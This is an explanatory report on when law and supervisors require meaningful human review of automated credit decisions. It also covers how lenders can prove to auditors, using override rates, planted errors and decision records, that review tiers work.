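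In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that referring uncertain cases often fails to make automatic decisions more accurate for the thin-file applicants who are not referred. A model that abstains on uncertain cases can become more accurate overall while the gap between groups widens. The next table shows how this could happen at an invented lender.

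| | Established files | Thin files | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy with no referrals | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Share referred | 25% | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the remaining automatic decisions | 97% | 80% | 94.6% |

The lender's overall accuracy rises from 88 to 94.6 percent. Thin-file applicants get twice as many referrals but no more accurate decisions, so the accuracy gap grows from 10 to 17 percentage points.

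Human review fails when the model is confident about its wrong answers. Jones and colleagues describe a model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to detect the tube instead. It may then be confident that an untreated patient is healthy. A credit model could similarly learn that having no missed payments means low risk. That is reasonable for someone who has borrowed for 15 years, but a clean record is weak evidence for someone who got their first card last year.

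Jones and colleagues tested models on five datasets of images and text, none of them about credit. In a test on pairs of sentences, letting the model abstain on half the cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent for the group with the worst results and from 77 to 95 percent for the next worst. In a test on photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

They also suggest comparing the actual results with a baseline that has the same total number of right and wrong automatic decisions, but spreads them at random over the cases that the model would have got right or wrong without abstaining. In the invented example, baseline accuracy would be about 95.5 percent for established files and 90.5 percent for thin ones. Actual accuracy for thin files is much lower, at 80 percent, so the lender's method of picking uncertain cases is itself widening the gap.

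As a correction, Jones and colleagues trained the model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. This made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires knowing each person's group during training. That is easy for thin files, since the lender can count the accounts, but harder for race, which a lender may not have on record.

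It may also work less well in credit, where Blattner and Nelson's changes to training did little to narrow the gap between groups.

A lender could set a stricter confidence threshold for applicants with thin files, which might make the remaining automatic decisions more accurate. But it would also send more of these applicants to human review, so they would get fewer wrong automatic decisions and longer waits. Collecting better data before the referral avoids this trade-off. If a $10 check of bank statements raises the model's confidence above the threshold, the applicant doesn't have to wait for a reviewer.

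## When does the law require a person to take part?

The main laws on automated credit decisions contain three kinds of rule on human involvement, and none requires a person to decide every application. The first bans solely automated decisions unless an exception applies. The second gives applicants the right to ask for human review after a decision. The third requires systems to be designed so that people can supervise them as a whole, whether or not they see a particular file.

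| Duty | Main example | Automatic declines | Referred applications | Automatic approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions | Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | Covered | Covered if the review is only nominal | Covered in principle, but few people object |
| Right to review | Article 18 of the EU's consumer credit directive | Covered if the applicant asks | Covered if the applicant asks | Nobody appeals an approval |
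| Design duty | Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Covered as part of the system | Covered as part of the system | Covered as part of the system |

The right to review matters most for confident automatic declines. These are never referred to a reviewer, but an applicant can ask for a person to review any decline. Suppose one in ten of the invented lender's 200 automatically declined applicants asks, and that these 20 are typical of the rest. Sixteen of them would repay. The good reviewer approves about 14 of those, plus one of the four who would default, and the lender gains about $5,000. But another 144 applicants who would repay never ask, so reviews on request correct only about 9 percent of the false declines in this tier.

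If the loans were a tenth as large, the lender would lose about $11 on each review. Lenders that make small loans therefore have a reason to care whether the law lets them refuse a review.

### The European ban and its exceptions

Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a legal guide, explains that this is a prohibition, so applicants don't have to invoke it. It adds that a person with genuine authority over the decision must actually use it. Having someone available to step in is not enough, and neither is a purely formal confirmation.

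The ban has three exceptions. A lender may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. For many lenders, the ban therefore works much like a right to human review.

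It is less clear when automation is "necessary" for a contract, since a person could decide almost any loan application given enough time. One example is the Datenschutzbehörde's *Bescheid* (2025), in which Austria's data protection authority ruled on a complaint against the credit bureau KSV1870 and an electricity supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the bureau could not show that any exception applied to its scoring, but the supplier could. The supplier received 6,000 to 10,000 applications a month and argued that checking them by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take about 18 full-time employees.

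That figure fits only the lower end of the range, because 10,000 applications would need about 30 employees. More importantly, it is based on someone reading every application. If the supplier turned down one applicant in ten, two employees could read all the refusals in a month with 6,000 applications. A lender that uses the same argument to automate its declines should expect someone to do this calculation.

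In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change that would remove most of this uncertainty. Under the change, a contract could justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it.

### When the score is the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited lenders' ability to avoid Article 22 by having an employee make the final decision after seeing a score (Case C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision.

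The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the bank might say that a person had made the decision while only the bureau knew how the score was calculated. The German court that sent the case to Luxembourg had found that the bank refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was poor.

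The ruling concerns an outside bureau, but its reasoning could extend to a lender's own model. If underwriters decline nearly every referred file with a poor score, an applicant could argue that the score was the decision and the underwriters only passed it on. The Court set no percentage at which reliance counts as strong.

Reviewers may have good reason to agree with an accurate model. But a court may well count a high rate of agreement against the lender, because it is easy to measure and similar to the evidence in the SCHUFA case. To show that its reviewers think for themselves, a lender needs other evidence, such as files in which they looked for new information and then agreed with the model.

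### What the applicant must be told

Applicants can contest a decision only if they know why the lender made it. In Case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer had a right to an intelligible explanation of how the check had actually used their data to reach the result.

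A mathematical formula does not meet this standard. The Court suggested that explaining how different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that the system would have approved the loan if their card debt had been €2,000 lower. An applicant who never had that debt would then know what to dispute. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

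Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for failing to explain credit refusals adequately, according to the authority's release *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (HmbBfDI, 2025). The company had automatically declined credit card applications from several creditworthy customers and did not give them enough information when they asked for reasons. The €492,000 reflects a considerable reduction because the company had cooperated and worked hard to improve its process. The company accepted the fine.

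These look like confident false declines, which a referral band misses. But the authority fined the company for poor explanations, not for deciding without a person. The Berlin authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000, also for not being transparent about an automatic credit card refusal (BlnBDI, *Computer sagt Nein*, 2023). So neither case shows how much human involvement a regulator would accept.

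### A right to review for European borrowers

*Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) gives consumers a broader right than Article 22 does. The right applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing, even if a person made the final decision, such as an underwriter who declined the applicant after seeing a score.

Under Article 18(8), the consumer can request and obtain human intervention, which has three parts:

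- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
- a chance to give the lender their own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision

The lender must tell consumers about this right. It must also tell applicants without delay if it rejects them. The notice must mention any automated processing and explain how to contest the decision, so more wrongly declined applicants should know that they can appeal.

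The right to give a point of view could make these reviews more useful than a second look at the same file, because declined applicants have good reason to supply favorable facts that the model did not have. They also have reason to leave out unfavorable ones, so the reviewer still has to check what they say.

Article 18 allows the lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations, so a reviewer cannot approve an application out of sympathy alone. It does not define "likely" as a percentage. Since four in five of the applicants the invented lender automatically declines would repay, a reviewer could presumably approve some of them without breaking this rule.

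Under the same article, a lender cannot cancel a loan or change it to the consumer's disadvantage on the grounds that it did the assessment wrongly, unless the consumer knowingly hid or falsified information. This makes it more important to catch false approvals before the contract is signed.

A directive takes effect through national laws, so details such as how quickly a lender must respond may differ between countries. Member states had to adopt their laws by November 20, 2025, and apply them from November 20, 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023).

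Small businesses have less protection than consumers. The directive covers only people who borrow for purposes outside their trade, and the GDPR covers only personal data. A self-employed baker who wants a loan for a new oven can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR but not Article 18(8) of the directive. If the baker's limited company applies instead, neither law gives the company a right to a human decision.

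### Design for oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. Article 14 requires the company that builds such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, override a result and stop the system. Article 26 requires a lender that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A lender that builds its own model has both duties.

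Neither article requires anyone to look at each application. A lender might be able to comply with a small team that watches approval rates, investigates odd results and can switch the system off. Such a team could limit the damage from a faulty software update, but it would not notice one good applicant with a wrong credit file. The right to review can help that applicant but does little about faulty approvals.

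The European Union gave lenders more time to prepare when it amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The National Law Review reported that the amendment moved the start of the duties for credit assessment from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. A summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives the same new date. The delay does not affect the GDPR or the consumer credit directive.

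### Britain's change of approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 largely replaced the ban in the British version of Article 22 with a right to review. Since February 2026, lenders have been able to automate a credit decision without meeting one of the three exceptions, unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as health records. They must instead tell applicants about the decision and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

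The new rules apply only if a significant decision had no "meaningful human involvement". To judge this, a lender must consider how far profiling produced the decision, a test similar to the one in the SCHUFA ruling. The Act allows ministers to specify what counts as meaningful.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data regulator, gave a more practical standard in AI guidance it wrote before the Act. Under that guidance, reviewers should take an active part rather than make a token gesture. They should weigh the system's recommendation against all the available data and any other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject it.

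A British applicant who is declined automatically can therefore demand a human review under the Act, but one declined by an underwriter after a proper review cannot use the same provisions to demand another. This gives the lender an incentive to describe its reviews as meaningful, and the applicant usually can't see what the underwriter did.

### Colorado and California

US federal law gives applicants no general right to a human decision on credit. It does give declined applicants a right to specific reasons, and some programs have their own rules. The FHA, for example, bars lenders from denying a loan solely because of the result from the FHA's scorecard. Two states will go further starting January 1, 2027, but only one state's rules are likely to affect most consumer lenders.

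The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers an automated output that is more than a trivial factor in a lending decision and affects the outcome. The act has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews, according to the law firm BCLP's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026). Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) says that under the adopted rules, an output may count as influencing a decision simply because the decision-maker looked at it. Both firms were writing about hiring, but the act uses the same test for credit. An application referred to an underwriter who sees the score will therefore normally still fall under the act.

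After a refusal, or an offer on terms bad enough to limit access to credit, the applicant can ask for "meaningful human review". The act defines this in more detail than the European laws do. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision and must:

- consider relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training for the review
- not default to the system's output
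- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the types of data behind it and the main factors that produced it

A lender has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's rules, adopted on November 19, list factors such as the harm to the consumer, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified staff. A lender that refuses to offer a review must support its position with specific evidence. The small-loan lender that loses $11 on each review could at least show its calculation, though the loss may look small beside the harm of wrongly refusing a loan.

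An earlier draft shows that the definition is difficult to put into practice. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would have required, whenever feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. It would also have barred management from steering the reviewer. A lender like Novuna, where an underwriter's declines go back to the same team, would have had to give the appeal to someone else in the team.

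But in one of the draft's examples, a very limited review is enough. A shopper applies for a store credit card at the checkout, and the system declines the application. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the shopper's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the decision, without examining the underlying evidence. That seems hard to reconcile with the act, which requires the reviewer to consider relevant primary evidence. Such a review would also miss an error in the credit score, as in the Equifax case.

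The draft also treated a full reversal as a sign that a review was meaningful, though a reviewer who reversed decisions at random would also produce many full reversals. The draft barred the use of automated decision technology to assist the review, although reviewers in the microloan experiments did best with both rich information and the algorithm's explanations. The department revised its human review provisions in October, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), so the final rules may differ on any of these details.

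A lender might still avoid the act by showing that the system did not influence the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) listed possible evidence, such as a decision-maker who recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. Participants in Green and Chen's experiment were most accurate with that sequence, so this legal incentive could also improve accuracy. The notice also listed a decision that went against the output. A lender that relied on this could end up rewarding overrides whether or not they were justified, which would harm some borrowers.

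Colorado's act exempts some technology that affects applicants. It does not cover a tool used only to summarize documents for a human reviewer, even though the tool's omissions can mislead the reviewer. It also exempts fraud prevention, so applicants may have no right to a review when a fraud filter wrongly blocks them.

The act gives lenders little special treatment. A creditor can put the act's information in the notice that federal law already requires, but must still offer corrections and review. *Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Law Rulemaking* (2026), from the lenders' trade body AFSA, argued that the act risks covering routine processes that federal law already regulates, and asked the state to align its rules with California's and the GDPR. Aligning with either could narrow the act considerably, since the GDPR's ban does not apply where a person really makes the decision.

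The Colorado act is not yet enforceable. Only the attorney general can bring cases under it, and xAI, an AI company, is challenging it in court. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to file a motion, and a court order prevents enforcement until 14 days after the court decides that motion (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026).

California's rules come from its consumer privacy law and cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. The rules do not apply to a lender if a person knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyzes it with other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. Where the rules apply, people can opt out of the automated decision unless the business lets them appeal to a person who can overturn it.

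Most consumer lenders will rarely face that question under California's privacy law, which exempts much of the data in credit reports and personal information collected under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. That information includes most of a consumer's loan application. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) observes in *A view from DC* that many automated systems may fall outside California's rules because of the limits of the underlying law. Colorado's act does apply to some of the data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

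Small-business lending may be an exception. The federal act covers financial products for personal, family or household use, so its exemption may not protect a lender that scores a baker's personal data for a business loan. In California, the baker could then have more protection than someone borrowing for a home kitchen, whereas the EU's credit directive gives the household borrower more protection.

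### The ten-second clerk

Suppose a lender wants to call its automatic declines human decisions. It gives a clerk a screen showing the model's decision, the main reason and a "confirm" button. The clerk confirms every decline, taking about ten seconds each, so the lender's 200 declines take about 33 minutes.

| Rule | Would the clerk's review satisfy it? | What the lender would still have to do |
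|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Almost certainly not, because it is a formal confirmation | Rely on an exception and usually offer human intervention |
| EU consumer credit directive | No, because the applicant has not asked or been heard | Explain, listen and review on request |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Not by itself, because the clerk needs competence, training and authority | Arrange effective oversight of the whole system |
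| UK Act of 2025 | Probably not, because the clerk weighs nothing | Inform applicants and offer human intervention |
| Colorado act | No, because the clerk defaults to the output | Offer notice, correction and, where reasonable, a real review |
| California rules | No, but most consumer loan data are exempt | Perhaps nothing, if the exemption applies |

None of these rules sets a minimum time, and ten seconds can be enough. If the lender's policy excludes anyone under 18 and the passport shows that the applicant is 17, the clerk only needs to look at the passport. The other files are a problem because nothing on the screen could lead the clerk to a different answer.

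To solve this, the clerk needs the file, the training to understand it and enough time to read it, as well as formal power to override the model. If the lender sets a target of 200 files in 33 minutes, the clerk cannot use that power in practice.

At 30 minutes per file, proper reviews of all 200 declines would take 100 hours. The lender could instead admit that the system makes these decisions, rely on a legal exception where it needs one, and properly review the file of anyone who asks. If 20 people ask, the reviews would take 10 hours. This is probably easier to defend than the clerk's 33 minutes, which give the lender almost no legal protection and don't improve the decision for any applicant.

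## How does a lender prove to auditors and regulators that the tiers work?

To convince an auditor, a lender needs records that would look different if the tiers were failing. A clerk who confirms 200 declines in 33 minutes leaves 200 records of a human decision, but none of them shows that the clerk exercised judgment.

The lender has four claims to prove. It should write down in advance which result would refute each one, because a bad figure is easy to explain away afterward.

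| Claim | Record | Test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender set the band for stated reasons | A dated memo with the costs, error rates and calculation behind both edges | Recalculate the edges and compare them with the live system | The figures give a different band, or the memo is newer than the band |
| Applications went where the rules sent them | Inputs, score, rule version and tier for every application | Run the month's applications through the stored version again | A different tier that no logged exception explains |
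| Reviewers exercised judgment | The model's recommendation, evidence added, reasons and time spent | Planted errors and blind second reviews | Reviewers miss most of the errors |
| Outcomes stayed within limits | Repayment, linked to the original decision | Compare default rates with predictions in each tier | A rate above the limit that the lender set before making the loans |

The invented lender would fail the first test. Its band runs from 4 to 10 percent, but its own costs and the good reviewer's error rates give a band of 3.0 to 29.5 percent. It may have a good reason for the narrower band, such as a shortage of underwriters, but the memo should state that reason.

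The second test needs no sample, because a computer can rerun every application overnight. The test shows only whether the system followed its rules, so it would miss wrong inputs such as Equifax's faulty scores.

### One application's record

An auditor can run these tests only if the lender keeps a record of each application and adds corrections without overwriting anything. The next table shows what the record might contain for the self-employed baker from the earlier example.

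| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and rule versions | Scorecard 4.2, routing rules 31 |
| Inputs | Copies of the application and credit report as the system received them |
| Score and uncertainty | Default probability 6%, plausible range 2% to 14% |
| Tier | Referral |
| Trigger for referral | Default probability between 4% and 10% |
| Model's recommendation | Approve, shown after the reviewer had recorded a first view |
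| Reviewer | Underwriter 12, authorized to approve up to $25,000 |
| Time spent | 26 minutes of work in the file |
| Evidence added | Two tax returns and a call to the applicant |
| Decision | Approve $10,000 |
| Reasons | Income dips each August, when the bakery closes, but the yearly totals are steady |
| Later repayment | No missed payments after 18 months |

The lender has to save a copy of the inputs because a credit report changes every month, and an auditor who orders a new one a year later cannot tell what data the system used. The recorded review time should include only minutes of actual work, since counting the time a file sits open unattended would make the review look more careful than it was.

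The written reasons are the easiest entry to fake. The Legal 500 article *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) warns that a credit memo that reads like a machine-generated summary may carry little weight with an examiner or with someone studying the file after a default. If a language model drafts the reasons, they will be fluent whether or not the underwriter read the file. New evidence is more convincing. For example, two tax returns added after the referral show that somebody asked for them.

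A detailed record can also hurt the lender. Legal 500 notes that a bank's risk alerts and its log of responses may become evidence that it departed from its own policy. A lender that suspects its reviewers of confirming every decision in ten seconds therefore has a reason not to record review times. If those times are missing, an auditor should ask why.

### A month of figures

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises US national banks. The OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin for banks and examiners, recommended quarterly or even monthly reports for banks that make many loans. Suppose the invented lender receives 10,000 applications in a month, ten times the number in the original table, and has good reviewers. For each referred file, the system records what the model would have decided at the 7 percent cut-off, so the lender can count overrides. The repayment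 figures come from a month 18 months earlier with the same mix of applicants.

| Measure | Result | Level that starts an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Applications referred | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | Below 17% or above 23% |
| High-side overrides of referred files | 146 of 1,100 (13%) | Above 20% |
| Low-side overrides of referred files | 762 of 900 (85%) | Above 30% |
| Defaults on automatic approvals | 120 of 6,000 (2.0%) | Above 2.5% |
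| Defaults on low-side overrides | 24 of 762 (3.1%) | 8.9% or more, the model's prediction |
| Defaults on other approved referrals | 18 of 954 (1.9%) | 5.5% or more, the model's prediction |
| Processing errors in audited automatic approvals | 0 of 252 | Any |
| Referral rate for thin and established files | 40% and 15% | Gap above 20 points |
| Approval rate for referred applicants with similar scores, groups A and B | 88% and 78% | Gap above 5 points |

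The audit found no errors, but because it checked only a sample, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. Three other figures need an explanation.

Underwriters approved 85 percent of the referred applicants whom the model would have declined. They seem to be good at picking out the bad risks, because only 24 of those 762 loans defaulted. If they had approved nearly anyone, about 68 should have defaulted, as the model predicted. The lender earned about $484,000 after fees with the reviews, compared with about $258,000 if it had approved all 900 applicants without any, so it should keep the reviewers. It should also move the cut-off to 13 percent, based on its costs.

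The override rate also depends on how the lender defines it. According to the OCC, banks with a cut-off band commonly counted only overrides outside the band. This lender has no overrides by that definition. The OCC considered the definition inappropriate because an examiner needs to know how well the bank judges marginal applicants. It recommended using the upper edge of the band as the cut-off, and dividing approvals below it by all applicants below it. This lender's low-side override rate is then 1,716 in 4,000, or 43 percent. Comparing two lenders' override rates therefore tells an auditor little unless the auditor also checks how each lender defines them.

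High-side overrides are harder to judge because of selective labels, so the lender can only estimate their effect from the model's predictions. The model predicted 60 defaults among the 1,100 applicants it would have approved. Of those the underwriters approved, 18 defaulted, which implies that 42 of the 146 they declined would have defaulted. On that basis, the reviews gained about $114,000 after fees. But if the model overestimated the risk and only 33 of the 1,100 would have defaulted, the declined group included only 15 of them, and the reviews lost about $72,000. The lender can't determine which is true from the monthly report and could find out only by approving some applicants at random.

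The repayment figures are also old, because the OCC estimated that a borrower's quality can take 18 to 24 months to become apparent. If the lender changes its rules every six months, its latest figures come from a system three versions back. The OCC also recommended logging events such as promotions and policy changes, so that later readers can see what else changed.

Grouping overrides by reason can be more useful than counting the total. An OCC bulletin distinguished overrides based on policy, on information the model lacks and on "gut feeling". If loans approved because of new information default at 2 percent and loans approved on gut feeling default at 9 percent, the lender knows to stop the gut-feeling overrides. The bulletin advised banks to phase out any type of override they could not show to be effective.

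### Checking overrides for discrimination

The last row of the monthly report compares applicants with similar scores. Underwriters approved 264 of 300 people from group A (88%) and 78 of 100 from group B (78%). Chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point gap between groups of this size. But a lender that makes a dozen such comparisons a month should expect a gap like this by chance every few months, so the next step is to read the files.

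The OCC told its examiners they could compare applicants from a protected group whom the bank had denied with applicants who had similar scores but were approved through an override. If the denied applicants were as well qualified, the bank had to explain why it had approved only the others.

The San Francisco Fed's *Overrides and Second-Review Process* (2003) collects views from lenders and critics of credit scoring. In it, credit-access researcher Dan Immergluck cites the Deposit Guaranty case, in which a lender favored non-minority applicants when it overrode scores. He also warns that a lender can leave the overriding to brokers, so that its own records show few or no overrides. An auditor who sees a very low override rate should therefore ask who prepared the applications and whether that person could choose which ones to submit.

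In the same collection, a vice president of Fifth Third Bank describes a committee that met weekly to review every mortgage the bank had denied to a minority applicant. The bank reported that its denial rate for African American applicants in its home market was 25 percent below the rate for all reporting lenders. The bank also had a training program and sales targets for neglected neighborhoods, so the second reviews may not account for much of the difference.

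### What a 1 percent override rate means

Suppose another lender's underwriters override the model in only 20 of 2,000 referred files. The model may rarely make mistakes that a person could find, or the underwriters may not be looking for them.

If underwriters never override a correct recommendation, the override rate equals the share of files with a discoverable mistake multiplied by the share of those mistakes that underwriters notice. A 1 percent override rate could therefore come from a team that notices every discoverable mistake when 1 percent of files have one, or from a team that notices only a tenth of them when 10 percent of files do.

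| | Good model | Idle reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Files with a discoverable mistake | 25 (1.25%) | 200 (10%) |
| Share of mistakes noticed | 80% | 10% |
| Overrides | 20 (1%) | 20 (1%) |
| Mistakes left in place | 5 | 180 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 40 | About 32 | About 4 |

A lender can plant errors in loan files to tell whether a low override rate means that the model makes few mistakes or that underwriters miss them. Because the lender knows how many errors it planted, it can measure the share that underwriters catch. Dividing the override rate by that share estimates how common real mistakes were in the files. The lender should count a planted error as caught only if the underwriter changed the decision, since an underwriter may notice a problem and still feel unable to overrule the model.

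Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones, so more of them may remain than this estimate suggests. A blind second review avoids that problem. An experienced colleague reviews 200 files on which the underwriter and the model agreed, without seeing either decision. If the colleague notices 80 percent of mistakes, they should find at most one or two with the good model and about 15 with the idle reviewers.

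Repayment data would not help much here. In both cases the underwriters approve almost everyone the model recommends, so the loans perform roughly as the model predicts.

### How federal guidance on overrides changed

American bank supervisors used to ask for evidence about overrides more explicitly than they do now. The Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance applied to all the banking organizations the Federal Reserve supervised, with adjustments for their size.

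The FDIC (2024) copy of that text includes the analysis of overrides in model monitoring. Banks were to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overrides performed. A high override rate, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, was often a sign that the model needed revision. The invented lender, with its misplaced cut-off, fits both descriptions.

The same guidance warned that model users are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. An underwriter with a sales target may question declines and let approvals through, which is a good reason to report the override rates for declines and approvals separately.

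The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on April 17, 2026.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, with allowance for size | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Overrides | Evaluate the reasons and track performance | No mention |
| Review of each model | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model |
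| Generative and agentic AI | Older than the technology | Outside the scope |

SR 26-2 does not use the word "override". The closest passages in the Federal Reserve's text are about "overlays", which are adjustments to a model that no longer performs as expected, and about tracking "exceptions" as part of a bank's documentation. Neither covers whether underwriters were right to disagree with the model. A bank could still include overrides in its general monitoring, which the guidance covers.

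The guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank whose models are so common or complex that they create significant risk. This could include a bank that decides most of its loans automatically.

SR 26-2 is not itself enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they may act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. SR 26-2 may also have more force than the label "guidance" suggests. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule.

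On the same day, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, including the advice on referral bands. The FDIC's 2007 credit card manual may still apply, since the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) lists two rescinded letters but not the manual. Under that manual, the FDIC's examiners review the number and types of overrides, check that managers read the override reports, and assess how overrides affect loan quality. They test the bank's own validation of the model rather than validating it themselves, so a bank that has never examined its overrides will have little evidence to give them.

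### Do routing rules count as part of the model?

The Federal Reserve's guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. The definition excludes fixed rules if no such theory underlies their design or use.

A rule that refers anyone whose address does not match is clearly excluded from the definition of a model. It is less clear whether a referral band is excluded. The case for treating the band as a model is stronger if the bank calculated its edges from the costs of defaults, lost customers and reviews, because an economic theory then underlies the rule and the exclusion does not seem to apply. A bank that chose 4 and 10 percent because they looked reasonable could argue that there is no theory behind its band.

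The safest reading of the guidance is that a bank should validate the score and the band together. The guidance warns that even a sound model can be risky if the bank misuses it, and sending the wrong applications to the automatic tier would be a misuse of the score. That risk remains even though a bank could argue that a routing rule isn't a model because it produces a queue rather than an estimate. Listing the routing rules in the bank's model inventory takes little work and makes someone responsible for checking them.

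### Newer examinations of AI

SR 26-2 does not cover a language model that summarizes documents for an underwriter. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on November 4, introduced a separate framework for examiners. Federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence," following an executive order in September.

The OCC's framework sorts uses of AI into four illustrative risk tiers. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the framework places real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second. A bank could therefore try to move a system down a tier by adding a person who confirms its decisions. But under the framework, a person who just clicks "approve" does not count as real oversight, according to a law firm's analysis cited in PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026). For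 uses with serious consequences, examiners may consider whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in (Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026)). Results from blind reviews and planted errors would be direct evidence of that ability.

Like SR 26-2, the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Better Markets, an advocacy group, argues that it ignores the risk of discrimination when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework's tiers do consider whether the bank can trace a result to a rationale good enough for a refusal notice, as Legal 500 explains. This does not fully answer the criticism, because a clear reason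 can still be discriminatory.

State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). They also supervise many nonbank lenders. In September 2026, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the state regulators' association, released a framework for examining the use of AI. It contains opening questions, a list of documents to request, examination procedures and an optional worksheet for rating each use of AI, according to National Law Review's *CSBS Releases Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Framework for State Examiners* (2026). Supplements for nonbank lenders cover vendors, model risk and consumer protection.

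Each state decides how much of the framework to use. Alabama will include it in scheduled bank examinations from 2027 (National Law Review's *Alabama Banking Department Letter Previews AI Framework for 2027 Examinations* (2026)). If a lender claims to use no AI, examiners could still ask for its software and vendor lists and its records of recent platform changes, as PYMNTS's *Exam Prep* reports, because a vendor may have added AI in a routine update. At a lender with review tiers, that update could change which applications go to a person.

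The state framework draws partly on the Cyber Risk Institute's framework, which has 230 control objectives. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, predicts that examiners will ask where each control operates and who owns it, and will want evidence instead of a narrative. That is better than accepting a policy document, but a lender could show that its human review step exists, has an owner and runs every day even if the reviewers confirm every file.

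### Giving the right reasons for a refusal

The decision record also determines what the lender must tell a declined applicant. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. Its official commentary specifies where those reasons must come from when a lender combines a score with human judgment.

| How the lender refused | Source of the reasons |
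|---|---|
| The score was too low | The factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the score, but an underwriter refused | The factors the underwriter considered, even if the score also used them |
| The score fell in a gray band, and an underwriter refused | Both the score and the underwriter's assessment |
| A fixed rule required a refusal, for example because of a bankruptcy | The specific factor in that rule |

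The reasons given for a denial generally come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. An applicant in the referral band has neither passed nor failed the score, so the reasons must come from both the score and the human review, as the third row shows.

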